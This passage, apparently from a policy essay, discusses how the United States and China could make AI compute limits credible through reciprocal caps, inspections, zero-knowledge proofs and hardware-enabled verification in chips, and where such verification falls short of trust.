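Equal limits can still leave the leader ahead. Even a common cap that made the leader switch off most of its chips would not erase what its researchers had learned or the models they had trained. The order of steps also matters, as it did in the Baruch Plan. A leader could make its offer more convincing by cutting its own computing first, in steps small enough to reverse if the rival didn't follow.

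A follower may still object that a halt leaves it behind. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Associated Press that the obvious question from Beijing's perspective is, if the United States wants help with safety while restricting China's access to advanced computing, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" (ABC News, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*, 2026). A leader that wanted to be believed would need a specific answer, such as a list of the restrictions it would lift and the inspections that would have to come first.

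Inspections could also expose secrets, including how to build a better AI system. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) treats the risk of espionage and theft as unacceptably high if an adversary joins a shared AI development project. It sees better prospects for monitoring, citing the START treaties, under which the United States and Russia checked each other's nuclear forces for years without trusting each other. It also suggests remote monitoring with *zero-knowledge* methods, which let one party prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A laboratory might use them to prove that a training run stayed below the limit without showing the model or the data.

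A leader that refuses inspections may be cheating, protecting its lead, or worried that thieves will copy a dangerous system. If it rejects even inspection methods that would protect its secrets, fear of theft becomes a much less convincing explanation.

The target may also gain from calling every sanction a bid for supremacy. The accusation is easy to make, appeals to the target's own public and may persuade third states to keep trading. In *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, a report in the state-run *Global Times*, Qi (2026) cites Chinese experts who say that Americans who want to slow AI down and those who refuse to are both trying to contain China. Beijing would probably make this accusation whatever the American motives were, so third states learn little about those motives from it. They may still believe it, and the American record on chips gives them reasons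 to.

The leader's best reply is probably an offer that also tests the target. Suppose Washington proposed a common cap, inspections by the same team in both countries and automatic relief from chip restrictions. If Beijing accepted, the dispute over motives would matter much less. If it refused and would not suggest alternatives, third states would have more reason to suspect that China also wanted to win. The test is fair only if the terms are fair, since a target can reasonably reject a cap set to suit the leader. A leader that expects a refusal can also make a generous offer without giving anything up, so third states should give more weight to terms that the leader has already begun to carry out.

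### Can verification replace trust in motives?

Wagman argues that the United States and China don't need to trust each other if cheating is easy enough to detect and has bad enough consequences that complying is the better choice. If Chinese inspectors could confirm that American data centres were keeping to a limit, it would matter less whether Washington had accepted the limit out of fear or calculation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also argues that verification lets countries coordinate despite substantial distrust.

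A government that was certain its rival feared catastrophe would still need to check that the rival had not cut corners. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that competition can tempt even well-meaning developers to neglect safety. A country that is breaking the rules might refuse to cooperate with a check, and an agreement could treat the refusal itself as grounds for a penalty, so inspectors would not always have to catch the violation directly.

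One proposal is to build the checks into the chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes an agreement in which states, ideally including all those able to make AI chips, would add special hardware to a large share of their data-centre chips to show each other that they were following agreed rules. The states themselves would enforce the rules by retaliating against any state that broke them or stopped proving its compliance, and the retaliation would probably include abandoning the rules too. This would make equal treatment easier to demonstrate, because American and Chinese chips would carry the same checks. But Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the technology may take several years to develop, and chips already in use would not have it.

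The Institute for Progress recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures and jointly develop guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities. The two governments could begin this work without agreeing on which danger worries them most. But joining the talks would be weak evidence of a government's motive, since a leader that wanted to win could join them and keep racing.

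Verification is only a partial substitute for trust because it mainly covers what states do with their computers. It can't show whether the sender will find a new reason to keep sanctions on a target, or whether it will pay a third state what it promised for lost sales. The leader might also comply for years and then withdraw with its advantage intact. Commitments on these points would need their own penalties or deposits.

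Verification could still make selective punishment easier to spot. A government that cuts off a rival and spares a friend can now say that secret intelligence showed the rival's project was more dangerous. If inspectors had to publish their findings in a standard form, Malaysia could compare a Chinese violation with a British one of the same size and see whether both led to the same penalty.
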